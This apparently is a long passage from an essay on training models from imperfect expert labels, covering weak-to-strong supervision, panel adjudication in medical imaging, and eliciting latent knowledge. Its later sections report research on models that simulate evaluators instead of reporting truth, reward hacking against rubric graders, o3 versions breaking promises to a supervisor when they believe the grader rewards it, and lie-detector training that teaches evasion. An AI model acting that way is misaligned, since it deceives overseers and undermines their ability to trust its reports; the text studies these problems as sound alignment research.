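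In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the supervisors differ on purpose. They trained up to five copies of a small model one after another on easy questions with known answers, and each new copy concentrated on the words, or parts of words, that earlier copies had got wrong. The copies then answered hard questions together, with more weight given to those that had made fewer errors. They then trained a larger student on these answers and the easy questions.

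On hard questions from QuaRTz, a set about how one quantity affects another, the student scored 83.3% with labels from a single supervisor, 85.7% with labels from the group and 87.5% with correct answers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the three scores were 45.4%, 46.7% and 51.2%. Students trained only on the easy questions scored 82.5% on QuaRTz and 45.4% on ARC, so the single supervisor's labels for the hard ARC questions did not improve the score. A hospital could apply this method by training each new pathologist on the slides that colleagues had misread. That could produce the specialist in the example, but only if someone knows the correct answers for some of the misleading slides.

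Experts may also have to judge cases unlike those they trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They used a weak model trained on ordinary photographs to label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, a student model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model.

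They then let the student learn how much weight to give each of three supervisors while it learned the task. Training started with equal weights and only the cases on which all supervisors agreed, then moved on to all cases and adjusted the weights. On tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the supervisors were right 66.9% of the time. A student with one supervisor reached 67.8%, one with three equally weighted supervisors 72.2%, and one that learned the weights 73.7%. Training on correct answers would have given 97.9%.

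The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct answers. That is encouraging, but the weights only reflect which mixture of labels is easiest for the student to match. With a panel of experts, a consistently applied misconception might also be easy to match, so the student could give the most weight to the experts who hold it.

### Should a developer drop the split cases?

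The simplest precaution is to train only on slides that all the experts agree on. In the slide example, this cuts the share of wrong labels from 22% to 4%, but it also removes 83% of the hard slides, which contain the faint signs that a student most needs to learn.

Filtering also makes the remaining misleading slides more harmful. Experts misread these slides 70% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts on them are wrong 98.6% of the time. A student that recognises the misleading feature would therefore learn the wrong answer with near certainty, but one that can't would benefit from filtering, because it would see mostly correct labels.

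This kind of filter has had mixed results in experiments. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a version that kept only the general-knowledge questions on which two weak models agreed. It raised the accuracy of a student with 13 billion parameters from 74.7% to 76.7%. In another model family, it lowered the accuracy of the three largest students by about one point each compared with training on randomly selected questions. Jeon and colleagues found that students scored 50.1% on average when they trained only on images on which all supervisors agreed, and 49.8% when they trained on all images. The full method, which starts with the agreed images and then adds the others, reached 52.0%.

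Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own filter, which relies on the supervisor's internal activations, also favours easy cases. In their chess experiment it kept mostly low-rated puzzles. To test whether easiness explained its success, they trained students on randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of ratings. This recovered some of the gain for the smaller students, but the largest student scored only 35.9%, compared with 38.1% when trained on puzzles of all ratings and 44.1% with the filter. For a capable student, correct labels seem to matter more than easy cases.

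**Agreement about similar cases.** *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps some disputed cases. Its models reason step by step about whether switching off one gene affects another. Having biologists check every step would cost too much, so language models judge each step, and a program checks how often continuing from it leads to the right final answer. Chan and colleagues measure how much these sources agree about each step and about the 20 most similar steps. They then sort the steps into four groups by whether the sources agree or disagree on each measure.

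They aim for equal numbers from each group, because they found that training mainly on either extreme hurts the student. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps.

Agreement about similar cases still can't separate hard slides from misleading ones. On Chan and colleagues' scale, where 1 means full agreement, a panel of five averages 0.93 on easy slides and 0.83 on both hard and misleading ones. The method could keep enough disputed slides in the training set, but a developer couldn't use it to identify which of them have the wrong label.

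**Replacing some supervisor labels with the student's own answers.** In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

| Accuracy | Science exam | Yes-or-no reading | Everyday reasoning |
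|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, ordinary training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective training | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training was the best of the weakly supervised methods on all three tasks, although it closed only 15% of the gap on yes-or-no reading questions. Unlike a filter based on agreement, it can overrule a unanimous panel. But the student needs questions with known answers to learn when its own answers are right, and Lang and colleagues took these questions from other datasets. If a developer used the panel's majority as the answer key instead, a student that read a misleading slide correctly would be marked wrong 84% of the time, and would learn to rate its own answers on those slides as unreliable.

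### Are human experts like weak models?

Burns and colleagues warn that small models may be poor stand-ins for people, because future models will probably be very good at representing human behaviour. The strong students in these experiments may have learned few features that predict a small model's mistakes, so they can more easily avoid copying them. Human misconceptions might be as easy to copy as the mistakes of the supervisor that used the student's own internal features.

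Burns and colleagues also warn that their strong models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, so the models' knowledge of the correct answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. If most pathologists misread some feature, the correct reading may be rare in print or missing.

The supervisors in these experiments also disagree for different reasons than experts do. Cui and colleagues' five models had all learned from correct answers to the same kind of question and differed mainly in their design and earlier training. Jeon and colleagues mostly used copies of one model that started from different random numbers, and they acknowledge that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. Pathologists often learn from teachers and textbooks, so they can disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, and a whole school can make the same mistake.

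Small models share errors too. Pairs of Cui and colleagues' supervisors agreed on about 75% of the science questions, compared with the 59% or so expected if their errors had been independent.

Some experiments, including those on chess games and handwritten digits, do use people's own decisions as the labels. The chess and digit models had not read what people write about the task, so these results don't test Burns and colleagues' concern. One test they suggest is to have third graders label the data, so that the supervisors are human and adults can still check the answer key. Agrawal and colleagues point out that no experiment of this type can include a person supervising an actually superhuman model.

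Suppose the student can easily represent the mistake that experts make on the misleading slides. With enough verdicts, it would learn all ten wrong answers. Correcting it would then depend on what it read in pretraining. If textbooks described the harmless change and warned that people often mistake it for atypia, the student could recognise the mistake and know the right answer. Selective training might then preserve that answer, if the developer had similar cases with known answers. If the textbooks repeated the misconception, the student's own answer would probably be wrong too, and the student might be as confident as the experts.

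## Predicting the verdict of a better-informed panel

When neither the votes nor the student's own knowledge can correct a misconception, a developer can still train the student to predict what the same or similar experts would say with more evidence, more time, better tools or a chance to discuss the case. Verdicts from such a panel cost too much to collect for every case, but a developer can collect them for some cases and train a model to predict them for the rest.

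### Four ways to improve a panel

| Improvement | Example | Errors it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information | A further test on the same tissue | Guesses due to missing evidence, and shared errors that the new evidence contradicts | Disputes about definitions and values |
| More deliberation | A second reading or a discussion | Slips, and misconceptions that some member can expose | Misconceptions that everyone holds |
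| Better experts | Breast specialists instead of general pathologists | Errors that further training corrects | Misconceptions of the whole specialty |
| AI help | Software that marks cells the reader may have missed | Oversights and inconsistent readings | Errors the software shares with the experts, and new ones if they defer to it |

The choice matters a lot in the 100-slide example. If the experts read every slide more carefully but keep their beliefs, they make fewer slips, but they also apply their misconception more consistently on the misleading slides, so fewer of them get the answer right by luck. Alternatively, they could get a further test that usually reveals the harmless change. The table gives invented figures for both cases.

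| Panel | Chance an expert is right: easy / hard / misleading | One expert, out of 100 | Model's top answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 / 0.70 / 0.30 | 78 | 90 |
| More careful, same beliefs | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.10 | 88.9 | 90 |
| Further test | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.80 | 92 | 100 |

Careful reading raises one expert's score by almost 11 slides but doesn't raise the model's, because the model had already averaged out the careless errors. The further test corrects the model on the misleading slides. But the model will see only the ordinary slide, so that slide must also contain a visible sign that distinguishes the harmless change from real atypia.

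### When specialists discuss their disagreements

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is about grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists each graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until they settled on one grade, a process called adjudication. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion.

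The table compares the graders with the specialists' final consensus on 1,813 photographs. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Grader | Share of moderate or worse cases found | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 0.91 |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 0.91 |
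| Each of the other ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority of the other ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 0.87 |

Discussion overturned the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6.2%, and in 97 of these the new grade was more severe. The majority had seen no disease in 80 of them.

A specialist also looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the consensus and the other ophthalmologists' majority. In 36% the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% came from artifacts, such as marks left by dust on the lens, which the majority had usually mistaken for disease. In 16% the two disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

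Some of these errors were shared, because the same lens marks appeared in many photographs and misled most of the ophthalmologists. The specialists also found grey areas in the official definitions, such as the line between moderate and severe disease, and resolved many early disagreements by agreeing on more precise rules. Adjudication therefore corrected slips and some shared errors, but it also settled contested cases by convention.

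The consensus has no outside check, and the specialists score better against it because they helped write it. Still, many of the corrections are probably real, because a colleague can point to a missed microaneurysm on the photograph.

Krause and colleagues didn't isolate how much the adjudicated grades contributed to the trained model's performance. They trained the model on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used 3,737 adjudicated ones only to choose settings such as image resolution. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased photograph above a random healthier one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC against the consensus rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986. Higher resolution alone raised it to 0.960, and the new model also had more training data and a different design.

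The adjudicated grades made it easier to see which changes improved the model. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated consensus, but by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote. A developer with only majority votes might have kept the lower resolution. The final model's weighted kappa was 0.84, about level with a single ophthalmologist's and below that of the specialists' majority.

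### New evidence and better experts

Discussion can bring out only what somebody on the panel noticed or knew. In prostate imaging, pathologists can examine tissue that the radiologists never saw. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared labels from the two sources. Radiologists outlined suspicious areas on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. After surgeons removed the prostates, a pathologist outlined the cancer on slices of tissue, and software mapped the outlines back onto the scans. In other versions of the pathology labels, a previously validated AI system labelled the tissue instead.

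The radiologists' outlines had only about 68% of the volume of the cancers in the tissue and detected them with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.84. Bhattacharya and colleagues then trained four kinds of neural network on scans from 75 patients. Models trained on the radiologists' outlines did worse than models trained on tissue labels. The models trained on the AI system's tissue labels reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 for aggressive cancers in surgical patients, and 0.87 to 0.88 in a separate group of 275 biopsy patients.

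These models used only the scans, as the radiologists had. The result suggests that scans contain signs of cancer that radiologists miss, and that a model can learn those signs from labels based on better evidence. The comparison probably understates the problem with radiologists' labels, because the researchers counted a radiologist's outline as cancer only if the tissue beneath it contained some, which removed the false alarms. But tissue labels can be wrong, since pathologists disagree about tissue too.

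Labels from better experts can also help. In *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a model to sort written reports of brain scans into normal and abnormal. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly abnormal with the share of abnormal cases the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.90 when trained on a neuroradiologist's labels and 0.76 when trained on a neurologist's, even though the neurologist had ten years of experience with brain scans and six months of training for the task. However, the study compared only one neuroradiologist with one neurologist, and neuroradiologists also labelled the test set, which favoured the model trained on the neuroradiologist's labels.

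Benger and colleagues also had neuroradiologists reread 500 of the scans. Labels based on the original reports separated normal from abnormal scans with 98.5% accuracy, but caught only 69% of haemorrhages and 60% of abnormalities outside the brain. Radiologists often leave out findings that don't bear on the referring doctor's question. A developer who only needs to tell normal scans from abnormal ones would gain little from paying for the scans to be read again.

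### When adjudication changes little

In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020), two pathologists labelled almost 40,000 cells from dogs' breast tumours as dividing or not dividing. They disagreed on 1,268 cells, about 3%. Aubreville and colleagues tried two ways of settling these disagreements, a discussion between the two pathologists and a deciding vote by a third. In the final dataset, the deciding vote gave 13,907 dividing cells and discussion gave only 30 more. A model's F1 was 0.790 with the discussed labels and 0.791 with the voted ones. With so few disputed cells, neither method could change much.

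AI help made a bigger difference. Software searched the slides for dividing cells that the pathologists might have overlooked, and the pathologists judged each candidate. This raised the number of cells labeled as dividing by 6% and the model's F1 from 0.707 to 0.785. Next, software arranged similar-looking cells side by side, and one pathologist changed 1,392 labels after comparing them. A second pathologist rejected only 109 of these changes, but F1 stayed almost the same.

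The pathologists relabelled the test slides in the same way, so part of the rise may be only because software can more easily predict labels that similar software helped to produce. If the software and both pathologists miss the same kind of cell, this method will not find it.

### Learning to predict the costly verdict

A developer can extend a small set of costly verdicts to many more cases:

1. Collect quick verdicts on many cases.
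2. Draw a random sample of those cases and collect the better-informed panel's verdicts on them.
3. Train a model to predict the better verdict from the case itself and, where available, the quick verdicts.
4. Test it on better verdicts that it didn't train on.
5. Use its predictions on the remaining cases, either directly or as training labels for another model.

Step 3 fails if the model is given only the votes. In the slide example, 30 hard and 10 misleading slides all have a 70/30 vote. With the further test, 90% of experts would side with the original majority on the hard slides and 20% on the misleading ones, which averages 72.5% over the 40 slides. A predictor given only the votes would therefore keep the majority's answer on all 40. To correct the 10 misleading slides, it needs the slides themselves and enough examples. A random sample of 50 expensive verdicts would include only about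 five misleading slides.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) applies the same idea to fact-checking, predicting professional fact-checkers' verdicts from ordinary people's ratings of a statement. It found that records of how those people worked, including their web searches, were also useful for the prediction.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach with about 25,000 judgments collected from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. In the other, they compared two quantities by rough estimation, such as a blue whale's weight and 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice, with up to six more minutes for the last revision. The models had to predict the last judgment, and in the hardest version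 they trained on only about 3% of these slow judgments.

The table shows the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Rough estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best model for each task, with all slow judgments in the training set | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best model for each task, with about 3% of them | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

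Hiding nearly all the slow judgments made the predictions only slightly worse, but the predictions of political judgments were hardly better than always saying 50%. One of the best models ignored the text of the question and pooled everyone's judgments on it, so it couldn't predict anything for a question that nobody had judged. Predicting full confidence in the correct answer did worst of all, because people were still unsure or wrong after several minutes. A model trained on such judgments would also learn people's doubts.

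Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. Extra minutes improved the judgments less than they had hoped, real differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and neither task had more than 2,500 questions. The slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) are subtitled "How to spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper". Language models have since become far better at reading such questions, so the weak results are poor evidence about current models. The lesson about the data still applies, because a predictor can learn little from slow verdicts that hardly differ from quick ones.

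### What a person would conclude after long reflection

The project was a first step in a larger plan, described in *Predicting Slow Judgments* by Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers. A model could learn to predict people's slow judgments quickly. People could then use tools like it to reach better judgments, which the next model would learn to predict. Evans and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its fast neural network learns to imitate a slow search through possible moves. But a chain of predicted judgments has no equivalent of Go's rules, which settle who won.

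Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes the idea to its limit in an online article, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. Imagine that a person has a few days to answer a question, with the usual tools, experiments and friends to consult. The person can also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately gives the answer that the same person would have reached in the same way. Christiano calls the result the person's considered judgment. In symbols, J gives considered judgments if, for every question Q,

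J(Q) = the person's answer to Q when they can consult J

A theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, even though the definition looks circular, provided that J's answers can be partly random. Chess is an example of why J might be powerful. A person who can't analyse a whole game could ask the oracle who wins after each possible next move. The oracle would answer by applying the same procedure to the following positions, and so on until checkmate.

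In practice, a very good predictor would replace the oracle. In 99% of cases, it would just predict the person's answer. In the other 1%, the person would also answer a training question with the predictor's help, and that answer would be added to the predictor's record.

Christiano points out a flaw in the first version of this scheme, which draws the training questions at random. Almost all random strings of text are meaningless, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still fail on every real question. The fix is to train on the kind of questions the system has to answer, just as the cases a panel labels have to resemble the unlabelled ones.

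It is unclear whether considered judgments would be good. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. Christiano hopes adults have passed a threshold the child hasn't, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and where they might be going wrong. But searching through many possible answers could turn up one that is persuasive and false.

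*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), an earlier proposal, went further by giving an AI system a precisely specified goal based on what a hypothetical person would decide after an extremely long reflection. Christiano thought the goal was not obviously terrible but did not regard it as an adequate solution. In later work he preferred to rely on what people actually conclude, because definitions based on what they would have said run into many of the same problems.

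### Objections to the better panel

The loudest member may win a discussion, so the value of the discussion depends on who persuades whom. The table applies three simple rules to the panel of five in the slide example.

| How the panel settles its verdict | Right on hard slides | Right on misleading slides | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority persuades the rest | 83.7% | 16.3% | 86.2 |
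| One member, chosen at random, persuades the rest | 70% | 30% | 78 |
| Anyone who is right persuades the rest | 99.8% | 83.2% | 98.2 |

If the most forceful member is no more accurate than the others, discussion makes the panel less accurate than a vote would. Discussion works best when a member who is right can show the others why, for example by pointing out a microaneurysm they missed.

In Krause and colleagues' study, specialist C's original grades were as close to the final consensus as the majority vote was. C may have been the most accurate of the three or merely the most persuasive, and we can't tell which from the figures. The specialists did at least grade independently before they talked, so a developer could see who had changed their mind. A second group that adjudicated the same photographs separately would be a stronger check.

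**Discussing only split cases leaves unanimous mistakes uncorrected.** The specialists discussed only photographs on which they disagreed. In the slide example, three experts would all be wrong on 34% of the misleading slides, and five on 17%. Adjudicating a random sample of unanimous cases as well would help catch such mistakes.

A developer who wants to predict the verdict of a better-informed panel has to decide which experts sit on it, what evidence they see and which definitions they use. In Krause and colleagues' data, for example, the specialists judged whether fatty deposits near the centre of the retina called for a referral, and they used a wider zone for the photographs that tuned the model than for those that tested it. Both sets were adjudicated, yet the same eye could need a referral in one and not in the other. The developer can write such choices down in advance and check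 whether another reasonable choice would change the predicted verdict.

**Nobody can check a prediction about a panel that never met.** When a panel has adjudicated cases, a developer can hold back some of the costly verdicts for testing. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a model that repeated the specialists' majority vote would match their adjudicated consensus on 93.8% of photographs but miss every case where adjudication overturned the majority. The developer should therefore score the overturned cases separately.

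A developer can't directly test a model's predictions of what a panel would conclude after years of reflection, because no such verdicts exist. The developer could instead train the model on verdicts reached in an hour and test whether it predicts verdicts reached in a day. Success would be some reason to trust its predictions of verdicts reached in a week, but much less reason to trust its predictions of those reached in a decade. Very long reflection might also change what a person cares about, which is why Christiano has suggested a few hours of thought under normal conditions as a safer standard.

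A misconception shared by the whole panel may survive deliberation. Physicists in the Aristotelian tradition thought long and carefully about how thrown objects move and still got it wrong. If every pathologist on the panel learned the same false rule, discussion could make them more confident in it. This is the most serious objection to targets based on deliberation alone, and I don't think it can be answered without new evidence. A further test on the tissue could expose the false rule, just as examining the removed prostates revealed cancers that radiologists had missed.

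### Ideal advisers and questions of value

For a question of fact, the better panel's verdict is evidence about an answer that exists independently of the panel. For questions of value, some philosophers think that a better-informed verdict determines the answer. *On the limits of idealized values* describes one such view, idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for you is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you, known as an ideal adviser, would want you to want. If they are right, the adviser can't be mistaken about what is good for you in the way a pathologist can be mistaken about a diagnosis.

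The best-known objections concern the adviser's point of view. David Sobel argues that an adviser who compares the lives you could lead has to know what it is like to live each one. A monk and a politician may each see the other's life as worthless, so full information could produce many conflicting verdicts instead of one. Connie Rosati argues that someone who had all this information might be so unlike you that their wishes would have no authority over you.

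One reply, published in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, is that Rosati relies on a milder version of the same idea. Rosati accepts that a person's good must connect with what they care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A panel with better evidence and a few more days is much closer to these conditions than to omniscience, so it largely escapes both objections.

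The view that your values are whatever an improved version of you would value still requires choosing the improvement. The same person might end up with different values after learning every fact, imagining each outcome vividly or debating with opponents, and the view doesn't determine which process counts. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that your hypothetical selves can't settle what you value unless you choose to let them.

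If a trial of paying kidney donors measured the cost and the number of lives saved, a model could predict how each of the economists who disagreed about the policy would vote after reading the results. Those who were uncertain about the facts might change their votes, but Pinelopi Goldberg's objection would remain, because it didn't depend on cost. When a model predicts that experts would stay divided after seeing all the available evidence, it can report a moral disagreement and how the experts split. A developer who trained it to give the majority's answer instead would be taking a side in that disagreement.

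## Reporting the truth versus predicting what experts would accept

A model that predicts a panel's verdict, even that of a much better-informed panel, tells users what those experts would say, while users usually want to know what is true. The two answers match when the experts are right, but a model that knows more than the experts will sometimes know that they are wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

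In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the security camera will show, and carries out a plan whose predicted video the owners like. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the video still looks fine. But a system that predicts this video correctly must have taken the swap into account, so in an ordinary sense it knows about the theft. The owners need a way to get that information from the system.

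Developers could train the system to answer questions about simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of model that could result:

- A direct translator works out what is happening and reports it in terms people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the same evidence and reports that.

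In the 100-slide example, suppose the model can read every slide correctly and also knows what pathologists tend to think.

| Slides | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | Right | Right |
| 30 hard | Right | Right |
| 10 misleading | Wrong | Right |

If a developer trains on the easy and hard slides and labels each with the population majority, both models match every label and have the same training loss, so the data don't favor either. They differ only on the ten misleading slides, the ones where the model could correct the experts.

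### Shared mistakes favour the simulator

In practice, some misleading slides enter the training set with the wrong label, so the simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does. If the labels are the majority verdicts of a panel of five, the simulator disagrees with about 7.0% of them and the direct translator with 13.8%. Random errors on easy and hard slides add the same amount to both models' disagreement, so the whole difference comes from the misleading slides.

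Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving training rule that penalises an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A panel could apply this by penalising only the answers that all five members reject. The direct translator would then receive about 1.75 penalties per 100 slides and the simulator 0.10. The simulator's advantage falls from 6.7 slides per 100 to 1.7, and some advantage remains because all five experts sometimes make the same mistake.

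They also suggest training another model to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong, and leaving out any case where the person then becomes unsure. This could remove misleading slides if that model knows about the harmless change and the experts take its warnings seriously.

The error rate that training can tolerate depends on how quickly the model learns to translate. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. In the slide example, about one in 24 unanimous verdicts is wrong.

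Better labels help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. In the vault, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video from what they know. A model that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but a model that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. It would fail only when a trick relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors. Similarly, labels from a further tissue test would penalise a model that simulates ordinary pathologists, but they can't distinguish the direct translator from a model that predicts the test result. Those two would differ only where the test is wrong.

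### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can ask about any of these and reward answers that match the measurements. They would also like to know whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. A capable model could infer this from the measurements, because sunshine affects them, but the developers can't check its answer directly.

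Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the model's own best guess. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken offside call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Developers can't see a model's beliefs, so they have to reward truthful answers and hope the model becomes honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to determine the answer, but the model may not answer honestly outside its training.

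The argument for the main theorem runs as follows:

1. An evaluator, such as a panel, rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
2. The evaluator is right in every training situation. "Say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" therefore call for the same answers throughout training.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, so the two goals call for different answers.
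4. A model that pursues the goal of saying what the evaluator believes, and does so perfectly everywhere, earns full reward in training.
5. If training could produce any model that earns full reward, it could produce this one.

Suppose the weather developers train only on days when the report makes the sky obvious, so their guesses about sunshine are always right. An honest model and a model that simulates the developers both get perfect scores in training. Both then receive the report for a cold, windy day that was in fact sunny. The honest model detects faint evidence of sunshine in the measurements and answers that the sun shone. The model that simulates the developers answers that it did not, because they would infer that from a cold, windy report.

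Even if every panel verdict is correct, training on those verdicts can't distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts what experts would accept. That requires cases where the experts would be wrong but the label is right, and a set of correct panel verdicts contains none.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result, that every fully capable model simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable when the model's best guess about the truth, given what it can see, differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The misleading slides lead to learnable mistakes, since a model that recognises the feature can predict that most experts will give the wrong answer. The hard slides do not, because the most likely verdict is still the correct one. The result doesn't apply to a student that can't recognise the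 misleading feature, but only because that student isn't fully capable.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main theorem covers feedback that depends only on the model's behaviour. It also assumes that, for all the developers know, training could produce any capable model. It therefore shows that training may produce a simulator, but it gives no probability and would still hold if training produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000.

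Real training starts from a particular pretrained model and probably reaches some solutions more easily than others. The theorem shows that developers need an argument about which solutions training tends to reach, because good scores can't replace one.

Developers could also use feedback that goes beyond behaviour, for example by reading the model's internal activations. However, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) finds that training with a lie detector can either make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

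The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If nothing in the model's representation of the tissue corresponds to "atypia" as pathologists use the word, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues leave this problem for later work. It matters in practice for contested slides, where even the pathologists use the word in different ways.

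### When the model is rewarded for approval

A model that imitates a panel copies its shared mistakes about as often as they occur, but a system that optimises for the panel's approval may select for them. Suppose one slide in 100 has an artefact that makes 99% of pathologists wrongly see atypia, while even an easy case of real atypia wins only 90% of the votes. An imitator will misclassify that one slide in 100. If an editor asks for the ten clearest examples of atypia in a huge archive, and the system ranks the slides by predicted vote, all ten will show the artefact.

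Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain, and a second language model, the grader, decided which items each answer met. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers, but its grades weren't used in training.

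Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the checklist items that the grader had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
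| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items before training, but by the end of training the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits it gave. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers a model learns to give in training. Similarly, a model that predicts a human panel's verdicts may be right about nearly all the cases in a test set but wrong about the ones another model learns to produce.

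The graders made mundane mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of an item, merely implied the required point, or mentioned something related. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

The medical model trained with the weaker grader also did worse on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended.

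A better grader did not solve the whole problem, because the checklist was also flawed. The three panel members preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training on a panel's votes can also make answers worse overall if the panel votes on a narrow question, however good its members are.

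The panel in this study was made up of language models, which can make the same mistakes as the graders, although its agreement with human experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact percentages could change with another run. The pattern did hold for two larger models trained with the weaker grader on medical questions.

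A model can win undeserved credit without any notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that pursues the developers' intentions and one that pursues the grader's approval behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend, as with the direct translator and the human simulator. The researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents in which the two conflicted. One version described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other version reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

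The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So more training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. The experiment concerns promises rather than reports of fact, and developers normally add safety training before release. Still, it is evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards something like simulating its evaluator.

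### Will training favour the direct translator anyway?

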